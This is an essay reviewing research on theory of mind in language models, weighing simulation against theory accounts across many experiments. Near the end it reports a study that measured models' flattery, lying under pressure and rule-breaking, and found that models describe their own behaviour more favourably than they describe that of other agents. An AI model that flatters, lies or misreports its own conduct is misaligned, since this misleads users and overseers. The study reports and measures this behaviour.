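Many people take a certain $5 over a 60 per cent chance of $10, although the gamble is worth $6 on average. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 problems of this general kind. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the option worth more on average, whereas people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48.

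GPT-4o's training data very probably covered people's attitudes to risk, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979 and many others have discussed since. If the model had used that information as a theory, it should have predicted that people would make fewer calculated choices. It seems to have lacked the bias itself and so failed to predict it in people, which is the mistake simulation theory predicts. Studies of later models support the assumption that models lack this bias. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains by default, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the risky choices of frontier reasoning models are close to rational.

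A wrong theory can produce the same mistake, however. People tend to assume that others are rational when they interpret what others do, and a model could learn this assumption from their writing. Liu and colleagues tested how GPT-4o infers preferences from choices, using 47 choices between sets of sweets and asking which suggested the strongest liking for one kind. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings and 0.95 with a model that applies Bayes' rule to rational choices. So GPT-4o treated people as rational both when predicting their choices and when inferring their preferences, which fits either a single causal model of choice or simulation by a rational machine.

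Liu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o could not have succeeded on the sweets task by remembering the original experiment, because they changed the format and shuffled the items. These changes rule out memory of particular answers, but the model could still have learned the experiment's published conclusion, that people treat others' choices as rational.

Surface cues can explain some of the results with gambles. A problem full of probabilities and dollar amounts looks like an arithmetic exercise, and an instruction to reason step by step makes the model more likely to calculate. Without that instruction, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational than people's choices, with a correlation of 0.28. But the problems about sweets contained no probabilities or prices, so these cues cannot explain the assumption of rationality there.

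Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually done. A model that made the choice itself would have given the same answers for monkeys as for people, so GPT-4o must have used some information about the target. It apparently had information that monkeys are poor at calculating, but did not apply anything similar to people.

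Later work suggests that "too rational" is an imprecise description. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models took the place of participants in published business experiments and appeared more rational than people on average. One experiment measured how far forecasters adjust to the latest figure, on a scale from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (follow it completely). In a stable market, where the best value is 0, people scored 0.59 and GPT-4 scored 0.16. In an unstable market, where the best value is 0.94, people scored 0.89 and GPT-4 scored only 0.33. GPT-4 adjusted less than people in both markets, which made it look more rational in the first and much less rational in the second. A simulation would produce this pattern if GPT-4 itself adjusted little whatever the market, but a theory that people are rational would not.

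Other findings show that a model can condemn someone else for reasoning as it does itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned a hypothetical person for using Bayes' rule in a problem where they had used it themselves. People do the same, to a lesser extent. If the models had judged the person by working through the problem again, they should have found her answer reasonable. But condemning someone's reasoning is different from predicting it, and a model could use a different method for each. The human finding had also been in print since 2019, so the models may have had information about how people judge such a person.

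## How can a test detect a theory of mental states in a machine?

A machine that predicts what people will do by one method and judges them by another isn't using a single theory for both. A tester looking for a theory can therefore check whether the machine uses the same principles to produce many different answers. Muchovej and colleagues did this with GPT-4o by comparing its predictions about fruit with its predictions about films.

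### Coherence, abstractness and consistency

Muchovej and colleagues look for three features that anyone with a causal theory of minds should show. One is coherence. If a machine has a model of how beliefs, desires and costs combine to produce an action, each of them should affect its predictions systematically. Another is abstractness. The theory's principles concern beliefs and desires in general, so they should work the same way whatever the beliefs are about.

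The third feature is consistency between predicting actions and inferring mental states, because a single causal model serves for both.

A theory can have all three features and still be wrong. A machine that assumed people always choose what they like least would make very poor predictions, but its theory could still be coherent, abstract and consistent. The test therefore allows for a machine whose theory of mind differs from a human one.

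### Jason's fruit and Jason's films

In the ContainerWorld task, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket in the opposite corner of the room. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, so there are nine possible arrangements. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, which gives nine possible pairs of beliefs. He likes apples, oranges or both, which gives three possible desires. GPT-4o had to predict which container Jason would open in each of the 243 combinations (9 × 9 × 3).

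MovieWorld has the same structure. The character, who can also be called Jason, is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can't watch both in full. Action films replace apples, and romances replace oranges.

Suppose Jason likes apples but not oranges. He believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, but the reverse is true. He should walk to the basket, because he acts on what he believes. In the matching MovieWorld case, Jason likes action films but not romances. He believes that the first film is a romance and the second an action film, but again the reverse is true, so he should wait for the second. A machine that answered from the facts would choose the box and the first film, as would one that considered only how far Jason had to walk or how long he had to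 wait.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a rule-based model of human judgement and of versions of that model that lacked one or more parts. An earlier draft of their study gives the percentage of the 243 combinations on which GPT-4o agreed with each model.

| What the comparison model uses | Agreement in ContainerWorld | Agreement in MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs (the full model) | 87 | 60 |
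| Desires and costs | 66 | 49 |
| Costs only | 74 | 45 |
| Beliefs and desires | 28 | 25 |

GPT-4o was closest to the full model in both worlds, so Muchovej and colleagues concluded that it may have a coherent theory. But the full model predicts that Jason will go to the basket in only 36 of the 243 combinations, those in which he thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. Always answering "box" would therefore match the full model 85 per cent of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o did. In MovieWorld, always naming the first film would have matched the full model much better than GPT-4o's answers did.

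We can also work out from the percentages where GPT-4o went wrong, if we assume that it always named one of the two options and that a comparison model counted as disagreeing whenever it had no basis for a choice.

| What Jason's beliefs and desires favour | Combinations | GPT-4o chose the basket | GPT-4o chose the later film |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basket or the later film | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| The box or the first film | 36 | 2 | 11 |
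| Neither | 171 | 27 | 86 |

When Jason had no reason to prefer either container, GPT-4o usually predicted that he would avoid the walk. When he had no reason to prefer either film, it predicted about half the time that he would wait. A single theory could produce both patterns if it treated walking as a nuisance but waiting as no trouble, which could be reasonable for someone with a free afternoon at a festival. Muchovej and colleagues also suspect that the change from effort to time lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the full model. The low correlation of 0.48 between its predictions in the two worlds is therefore weaker evidence against an abstract theory than it seems.

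This doesn't justify the 11 answers in the middle row, where GPT-4o said Jason would wait an hour and a half for a film he expected to dislike when he could have gone straight in to one he expected to like.

### From the action back to the mind

Muchovej and colleagues also told GPT-4o what Jason had done and asked it to infer his beliefs, his desires or both. Its inferences in one world correlated with the matching inferences in the other at 0.78 for beliefs alone, 0.39 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.18 for desires alone. GPT-4o's treatment of waiting could explain part of the drop, because someone who doesn't mind waiting may choose the later film without disliking the first. But waiting should still have made a dislike of the first film more likely, so this is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

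To test consistency, Muchovej and colleagues first used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should have inferred, given its own predictions of what Jason would do. Its actual inferences matched the calculated ones poorly in both worlds. The researchers then tried a more lenient check, which a machine could pass without following Bayes' rule. Suppose GPT-4o infers that Jason walked to the basket because he thought there were apples in both containers. To pass, it must also have predicted that someone with this belief would walk to the basket. If it had predicted that he would open the box, its explanation of the walk contradicts its own prediction.

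In ContainerWorld, the beliefs GPT-4o inferred led back to the observed action 78 per cent of the time, the desires 58 per cent, and the two together 56 per cent. In MovieWorld, the figures were 81, 83 and 89 per cent. Each world had only 18 questions about beliefs and desires together, and guessing would get about 9 right, since each action was the observed one in half of them. GPT-4o got 10 right in ContainerWorld and 16 in MovieWorld, so it was less consistent with itself in ContainerWorld, where its predictions were more humanlike.

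### How much follows from GPT-4o's failure?

Muchovej and colleagues ran the study in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering. They expected other language models to perform similarly but tested none, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on a newer model.

Studies of other tests disagree about how much extended reasoning helps. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models cope better with changes to the prompt or the task. They think these models find the solution more reliably, rather than reason about minds in a new way. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improved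 their scores. ContainerWorld is so small that a current model could probably write out Jason's options and compare them. A model that passed this way would have used a theory in its written reasoning, whatever method it uses when it answers immediately.

Muchovej and colleagues also hold GPT-4o to a standard that people may not meet. The full model is a set of rules, and they didn't report how people answer the same questions in both worlds. People may find a long wait more or less of a nuisance than a short walk, so their correlation might be well below 1. They could fail the abstractness test and still have a theory in the broad sense that Stich and Nichols use.

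A pass would not establish that a machine uses a theory, either. A machine could also pass by putting itself in Jason's place and choosing for itself, provided its own choices were orderly. If it minded walking but not waiting, it would even show the same difference between fruit and films that GPT-4o showed. The test is better at exposing a machine that relies on surface cues than at distinguishing theory from simulation.

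### Training on one test and taking another

Another way to look for abstract principles is to train a model on one set of questions about minds and test it on another. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The researchers trained the model on seven combinations of three test collections and kept a fourth, OpenToM, for the final test.

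Training on FANToM, a collection of conversations that characters join and leave, raised the model's accuracy on new FANToM questions from 27 per cent to over 90. On OpenToM, however, the seven trained models scored between 57 and 62 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the untrained one. The advantage also nearly disappeared on FANToM when the question format changed. When asked to list all the characters who knew a certain fact in a conversation, the best trained model scored 46 per cent and the untrained one 43.

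Results on a third collection, Hi-ToM, suggest that the models had learned to answer without working through the characters' beliefs. Its questions nest up to four beliefs inside one another, as in "Where does Alice think Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the beans are?" The untrained model got 66 per cent right with one belief and 34 per cent with four. After training only on questions with one to three beliefs, it got 73 per cent right with one and 94 per cent with four. Someone who was working through the beliefs should find four harder than one.

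Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that would explain this. A model that always names the place where the object was when the first character in the question left the scene would correctly answer 95 per cent of Hi-ToM questions, and 99 per cent of those with three or four beliefs. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight popular collections they examined, including all three that the earlier researchers had used for training.

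They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ExploreToM, one of the four. Its accuracy rose from 62 to about 95 per cent on new ExploreToM questions but fell from 44 to about 35 per cent on Hi-ToM. On collections without known shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked better than training on correct answers alone, and some of the improvement carried over to other collections. The earlier failure may therefore reflect bad training material more than a limit on what small models can learn. The fall on Hi-ToM is harder to interpret, because a model could have scored well there without considering anyone's beliefs.

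Transfer is good evidence that a model has learned something more general than the quirks of one collection, but what it has learned need not be a theory of minds. A model that got better at tracking who was in which room would also improve on several collections at once.

### Saying what Mary knows and using it

A person with a theory of minds uses it even when nobody asks her what someone believes. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do the same, using 1,147 two-sentence stories, including the one about Mary and the mouldy chips. Each story comes with three questions. In Mary's story, they are whether she is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 21 models.

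| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 50 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 64 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 74 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 84 | 60 |

Guessing would be right half the time, but GPT-4o was right only 15 per cent of the time, so it usually blamed people for ignoring something they could not have known. The word "reasonable" may explain some of these errors, since buying mouldy chips does turn out badly. The question about what Mary will do avoids that ambiguity, and GPT-4o did no better than chance on it.

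Telling a model to think step by step doesn't always help. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o gave lengthy reasoning for why the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but didn't address how the neighbour could have known about the snake.

When Gu and colleagues then reminded models of their own answers about what the character knew, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50 to 83 per cent on actions and from 15 to 42 per cent on judgements. It could often infer what Mary would do from her ignorance, but it tended not to consider her ignorance without a prompt. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction, between recognising that a situation calls for thinking about someone's mind and doing so correctly. They argue that most tests measure only the second ability, because their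 questions make it obvious that beliefs matter.

However, SimpleToM probably exaggerates the gap. The character asked about never knows the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and a model that always said no would score 100 per cent on it. Llama-3.2-1B scored 92 per cent on this question, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62 per cent, which suggests that some of the high scores come from a tendency to answer no. Pairing each story with a version in which the character knows the fact, such as one where Mary sees the mould, would reveal this tendency. Gandhi and colleagues did this with Noor and the swap.

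Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models cannot use what they can state, or can use it but don't. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99 per cent of the questions about knowledge correctly but only 29 per cent of those about actions. A reminder raised its score on actions to 63 per cent, and adding a little training on an answered question from a related story raised it to 70 per cent. So with this help the model could do much of what it had failed to do unaided. Gu and colleagues had measured 88 and 39 per cent for the same model, so the size of the gap also depends on the method.

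Saxena and colleagues found that showing Llama-3.1-8B example questions with their answers raised its accuracy on actions from 29 to 66 per cent but lowered its accuracy on judgements from 26 to 14 per cent. This counts against the view that the model has a single causal theory which it sometimes fails to use. If both kinds of answer depended on the same understanding of Mary's ignorance, they should have improved together. They tested only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so larger models may not show this pattern.

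The gap also appears when models have to act. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models made much better strategic choices when the researchers listed what each player knew, even though the ordinary version of the task contained the same information. Reasoning models usually wrote out such a list before acting. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 image-and-text models and found that telling them how deeply to reason about other agents' beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour. But most of the models also failed to produce coherent non-verbal signals, so trouble with beliefs was not their only problem.

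If models have the right knowledge but don't connect it, training them to state the connection might help. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short rule before answering. For Noor, the rule might be that if she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the customer's drink. This applies the practical syllogism to a single case. Models trained this way averaged 74 per cent across four collections, compared with 67 per cent for models trained to reason freely. The gain averaged about 11 percentage points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, where Zhong and colleagues had found shortcuts, but only about 2 on OpenToM, where they had found none.

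The rules were not always good. When Oh and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the rules that their smallest models had written, its accuracy fell, although those models had generally done better after learning to write them. The training rewarded a correct answer and the right format, so a model could earn the full reward with a rule that was false or that it didn't use. To check whether a model uses its rule, a tester could replace it with a false one, such as "Noor throws away any milk she believes is oat", and see whether the answer changes to match.

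## How can a test detect simulation in a machine?

Simulation involves no rule that a tester could replace with a false one, so to detect it, the tester has to find out whether the model works out Noor's belief with the process that would give it the same belief in her place. Aoki and Kawahara looked for this process in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as the models answered BigToM's false-belief questions.

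### Putting "you" in Noor's place

Aoki and Kawahara reasoned that if a model takes Noor's perspective, its activations for her story should contain those it would have if it were in her situation. To find these activations, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each story in the second person. In the rewritten story, the model is the barista, who wants to make the cappuccino and fills the pitcher with oat milk. The story ends before the swap because Noor doesn't know about it. The question is now what "you" believe the pitcher contains, and the possible answers begin with "I believe". They also rewrote the version in which Noor sees the swap, without leaving out any sentences.

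The experiment then had five steps.

1. They recorded the activations at the end of the text, just before the model answers, for Noor's original story and for the rewritten story without the swap.
2. Using 80 per cent of the stories, they fitted a linear map, a fixed set of weights that turns the activations for an original story into roughly those for its rewritten version.
3. For each remaining story, they changed the original activations so that the map would turn them into something close to the activations for "you saw the swap".
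4. They counted how often the model's answer flipped, in Noor's case from oat milk to almond milk.
5. As a control, they aimed at the rewritten story without the swap, which should leave the answer alone, and subtracted the flips this caused.

Fitting the map shows only that the two sets of activations are related. We can test whether the model uses what they have in common by changing the activations. If the model works out Noor's belief from an imagined perspective, adding the swap to that perspective should make it answer "almond milk".

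In symbols, let x be the activations for Noor's story, W the map and t the activations for "you saw the swap". Aoki and Kawahara replaced x with the x′ that minimises

|Wx′ − t|² + α|x′ − x|²

The number α sets the penalty for moving far from the original activations. When α was very small, the activations changed so much that the model produced something other than "a" or "b". When α was large, the answer stayed the same.

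### Nine answers out of forty

Aoki and Kawahara tried 11 values of α at every fifth layer, for a total of 176 settings per model. They tested each setting on about 40 stories, so a single story can change the net effect by about 0.025. The table shows the largest effects and the number of settings with a net effect in each direction.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest net effect | 0.23 (9 stories), layer 75 of 80 | 0.20 (8 stories), layer 75 of 80 |
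| Largest effect in the wrong direction | 0.10 (4 stories), layers 35 and 40 | 0.12 (5 stories), layer 80 |
| Settings with a positive net effect | 46 | 19 |
| Settings with a negative net effect | 16 | 15 |

If a story that flips under only one of the two interventions were equally likely to flip under either, nine such stories would all favour the "you saw the swap" intervention by chance once in 512 (2⁹) tries. That would be good evidence if Aoki and Kawahara had chosen the layer and α beforehand, but they report the best results from 176 settings, measured on the same stories they used to compare the settings. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar results, so these are not 176 independent chances. Even so, they could have chosen the setting using half of the test stories and reported its effect on the other half.

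Chance is a less plausible explanation for Llama's results, where positive effects outnumber negative ones by nearly three to one and appear in several layers. The evidence from Qwen depends on layer 75. In Qwen's other layers, 13 settings had a positive effect and 15 had a negative one.

The map is another weak point. Each model's activations are a list of 8,192 numbers, so the map has about 67 million weights, and Aoki and Kawahara fitted it to fewer than 160 stories. A map this flexible can fit its training stories very closely without capturing anything general. The control partly guards against this, because a map that works badly on new stories should cause flips under both interventions.

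It also matters where the effect occurs. At layer 75, the model has only five layers left before it answers, so the activations there may represent the answer and not Noor's perspective. Aoki and Kawahara averaged the activations for the rewritten stories over both orders of the options, so the target doesn't favour "a" or "b". But the target can still represent almond milk as the answer, and the last five layers could turn that into the right letter.

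Other work also suggests that a perspective should appear in earlier layers. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to detect 45 kinds of mental activity in Gemma-3-4B. The probes worked best in the early-middle and middle layers, and the paper suggests that late layers prepare the next token and may overwrite earlier information. Llama did show a net effect of 0.18, or seven stories, in layer 45. That effect is harder to dismiss as the finished answer, but it is another result picked from many.

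### The story they left out

The rewriting both replaced Noor with "you" and removed the swap. To find out which change mattered, Aoki and Kawahara needed a control story without the swap that is still about Noor, in which she wants to make the cappuccino and fills the pitcher with oat milk. They could have fitted a second map from the original stories to control stories like this one, and then aimed at the ordinary version in which Noor sees the swap.

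If the control stories flipped as many answers as the "you" stories, the result would show only that the activations for a false-belief story resemble those for a shorter story with the same answer, and that pushing them towards a story with the other answer sometimes changes the answer. A model that used a theory or relied on surface cues could behave in the same way, so the result would not be evidence that the model puts itself in Noor's place. If the "you" stories flipped clearly more answers, the second person would be contributing to the effect.

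Aoki and Kawahara say that a net effect of 1 would indicate perfect alignment with simulation theory, but even that result would not establish simulation. A model using a theory could produce the same effect if it applied the same principles to "you" and to Noor, as Gopnik thought people do. Aoki and Kawahara also didn't look for anything like the paired deficits in patients, because they changed only the activations for Noor's story, not the process behind the model's own beliefs.

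They describe their conclusion as partial. They say the effect is small compared with the ideal, the models may also use heuristics, and a linear map may miss part of how the models represent perspectives.

### Asking a model to take a perspective

Other researchers have tried to produce simulation by prompting models for it. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes SimToM, an early method based on simulation theory that uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model lists the events in the story that the character knows about. The second contains only those events and the test question. With SimToM, GPT-3.5's accuracy on BigToM's false-belief questions rose from 41 to 71 per cent, and GPT-4's accuracy on a collection called ToMi rose from 26 to 88 per cent.

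These gains don't show that the models simulated anyone. Once the swap is gone from the text, a model can answer by naming what the pitcher contains, without reasoning about Noor. Deciding what to remove is the difficult part, and a model can do that by applying a principle about seeing and knowing. When Wilf and colleagues paid people to do the filtering, and therefore the mindreading, GPT-3.5 got 96 per cent of the false-belief questions right in both collections.

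A variant of the method supports this explanation. Wilf and colleagues combined the two steps in a single prompt, which also told GPT-3.5 to imagine being the character. The prompt still contained the whole story, and accuracy fell to 51 per cent on BigToM and 59 per cent on ToMi. The ToMi score was lower than the 67 per cent GPT-3.5 achieved with no special instructions. Telling the model to imagine being the character was therefore not enough while the event hidden from the character remained in the text.

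Wilf and colleagues acknowledge that their method works by hiding information, and that understanding people often requires adding some. They tried it on 30 questions about real blog posts and similar texts. In one post, the writer wondered why someone had not answered a message. GPT-3.5 used a passing mention of studying to suggest, correctly, that the person was busy with schoolwork, but it made things up for other questions.

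In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) avoided the filtering problem by using conversations and stories in which nothing changes without a character's knowledge. Their method, Shoes-of-Others prefilling, writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. For a question about Sally, the answer begins "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes." They compared this with the usual opening for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about what one character believes, intends, wants, feels or knows.

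| Model and test | No opening | "Let's think step-by-step" | "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, conversations | 55 | 64 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B, stories | 49 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama-3-70B, conversations | 81 | 80 | 83 |
| Llama-3-70B, stories | 66 | 61 | 68 |

For the smaller model, more than half of each gain also came from the step-by-step opening, which doesn't mention perspectives. The larger model gained only two points on each test. When Shinoda and colleagues gave the same sentence as an instruction in the prompt, it lowered the smaller model's scores on both tests.

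They also tried openings without the character's name. "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes" brought Llama-3-8B down to 29 per cent on the conversations, and "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others" brought it down to 16. The second score is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The two openings mean the same thing, and an instruction that worked by making the model imagine someone's situation should not depend so much on word order.

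The name may help only because it identifies whose mind the question is about. Shinoda and colleagues could have checked this with an opening such as "Let's look at what the text says about Sally". Their own explanation is that the shoes opening leads to written reasoning that better accounts for the final answer. Accuracy tended to improve more where GPT-4o mini judged the reasoning that followed the shoes opening to be better. But good reasoning about Sally could apply principles to what she wants and knows, so this explanation doesn't favour simulation over theory.

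### Keeping Noor's belief apart from the facts

To simulate Noor, a model has to keep her view of the milk separate from what it has read about the swap. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of both in Mistral-7B. They gave it Noor's story followed by a statement, for example that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was. Probes on many of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text, could predict whether the statement was true. Only probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers could predict what Noor would think, with an accuracy above 80 per cent.

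Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by shifting its activations in the direction that the probes associated with "Noor believes it, but it is false". The table gives the percentage of belief questions that each model answered correctly before and after the shift.

| Model | False-belief version | True-belief version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 → 66 | 95 → 85 | 31 → 58 |
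| DeepSeek-7B | 47 → 74 | 73 → 63 | 37 → 38 |

Pushing in a random direction made almost no difference, so the direction matters. But only Mistral became better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and its score for getting both right hardly changed. With 74 per cent correct on one version and 63 per cent on the other, that score had to be at least 37 per cent. The intervention seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to give the false-belief answer whatever Noor saw.

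In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the search in 12 models. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights might find a pattern in anything, so as a control they also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. These probes did no better than chance. With the real labels, a probe could read the facts with 95 per cent accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Noor's belief was harder to detect, with probes reaching about 80 per cent in Llama-2-13B and 60 per cent in a Pythia model of similar size. Irrelevant changes, such as adding ten random tokens before the statement, made it even harder.

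Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, using the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers about beliefs. With steering, Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right on 91 per cent of items, up from 47 per cent. A mere preference for false-belief answers could not have produced this improvement. They suggest that the difference isolates the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But because they computed it from right and wrong answers, it may represent something more general about right answers.

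Chulo and Joshi applied the same kind of steering to Gemma-3-4B and measured the changes with their 45 probes. Signs of emotional processing increased and signs of analytical processing decreased, so they concluded that emotional understanding underlies successful perspective-taking in language models. Their results are a poor basis for a conclusion about success, because steering raised the model's accuracy only from 33 to 47 per cent on questions with two options, where guessing would get 50.

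*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports separate representations in a model that processes video, so the finding extends beyond written stories. But theory theorists expect such representations as much as simulation theorists do, since Leslie's mechanism, for example, would produce them. The probes can show that a model represents someone's belief, but not whether it arrived at that representation by forming the belief off-line or by applying a principle about what people see.

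### Can a model predict itself?

A model that uses its own choices to predict Noor's must be able to work out what it would choose in a situation it isn't in. One way to test this is to ask the model about itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a standard for such tests, under which a model has privileged access to its own states only if it can report them better than another model can from the same prompt and output.

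In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied a similar standard to behaviour. They asked models questions such as what the second character of their answer would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and they did badly until the researchers fine-tuned them on records of their own answers. After this training, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time on new kinds of prompt, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself at 49.4 per cent and Llama predicted it at only 36.6, so GPT-4o wasn't simply the weaker predictor.

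Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves: they work out internally what they would write, then report its second character. Philosophers would call this off-line simulation, with the model simulating itself. Another experiment supports the idea. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered, but it received no further training in predicting itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35 per cent of the time and its old ones 22 per cent.

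The failures also fit self-simulation. The models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive, perhaps because they can't produce a long text internally before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5 per cent of the time.

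Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so it may predict itself best without any special access. To allow for this, they compared the grammar judgements and probabilities of 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. Once they accounted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's, either for grammar or for choosing the better continuation of a sentence.

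This is a good argument against privileged access, but a weaker one against simulation. Goldman's account implies that a simulator will predict others well to the extent that they resemble it, so it should succeed with a near-twin. A stronger objection to simulation is that, in the same study, the models' answers about grammar agreed only weakly with their own probabilities (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A model that used its own probabilities to answer should have done much better. But Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had also found that models had little ability to do so before training.

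*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and says this is because they have access to the abstractions they have learned. But it denies that the results show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. A simulator may not need such awareness, since on Gordon's version of simulation theory, someone can simulate another person without introspecting.

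Training can also teach models to predict themselves in more natural cases. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change their response. For example, renaming the inputs of a small computer function nearly eliminated a mistake Gemma-3-27B had been making about the function. The trained models improved at this even on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on. However, they may not have simulated themselves, because they could have learned how such edits affect language models in general.

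The largest comparison supports this more general explanation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behaved in nine sets of tests on behaviours such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking rules. They then asked for predictions of how often the behaviour would occur in each situation, and correlated these with the measured rates.

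| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation with what it did |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
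| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The main difference was that models described their own behaviour more favourably, putting harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than a model of themselves. This is close to what Gopnik said about people, except that the models' theory came from human writing and, presumably, from examples of how assistants respond.

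The result is compatible with that of Binder and colleagues, who studied short answers and trained the models first, but it makes it less likely that an untrained model uses its own decisions to predict complicated behaviour. However, stating how often one would lie under pressure is different from making the choice off-line. People also describe themselves inaccurately, and a simulation theorist would not expect someone's opinion of her own honesty to determine what she predicts Noor will do. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the overall evidence for privileged access in language models as mixed.

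Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed answers comes closest to the test that simulation theory needs, although it asked the model only about itself. The virtual café experiment would also ask about Noor. If fine-tuning a model to avoid extra trips also changed its predictions about her, that would be better evidence for simulation than a flipped answer in layer 75. But the fine-tuning might have taught the model that people in general dislike extra trips, so a researcher would need to ask it separately about people in general.

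## Which test design suits which question?

Training a model to avoid extra trips, then asking it about Noor and about people in general, would be a lot of work, and not every tester needs the result. The evidence testers need depends on what they want to claim. A café owner who wants a model to predict which customers will complain may not care how it does so, as long as it stays reliable when new kinds of customer come in. A company that sells a chatbot may want to claim that, when asked about people, it gives the answers a person would give. A psychologist may want to claim that a model reaches its answers the way people do.

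In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman think researchers disagree about whether these models have theory of mind largely because they do not say which claim they are testing. Most positive studies show that models give the same answers as people, while most negative studies use altered questions to argue that models do not reach those answers the way people do. Both can be right, so more studies of either kind will not settle the disagreement.

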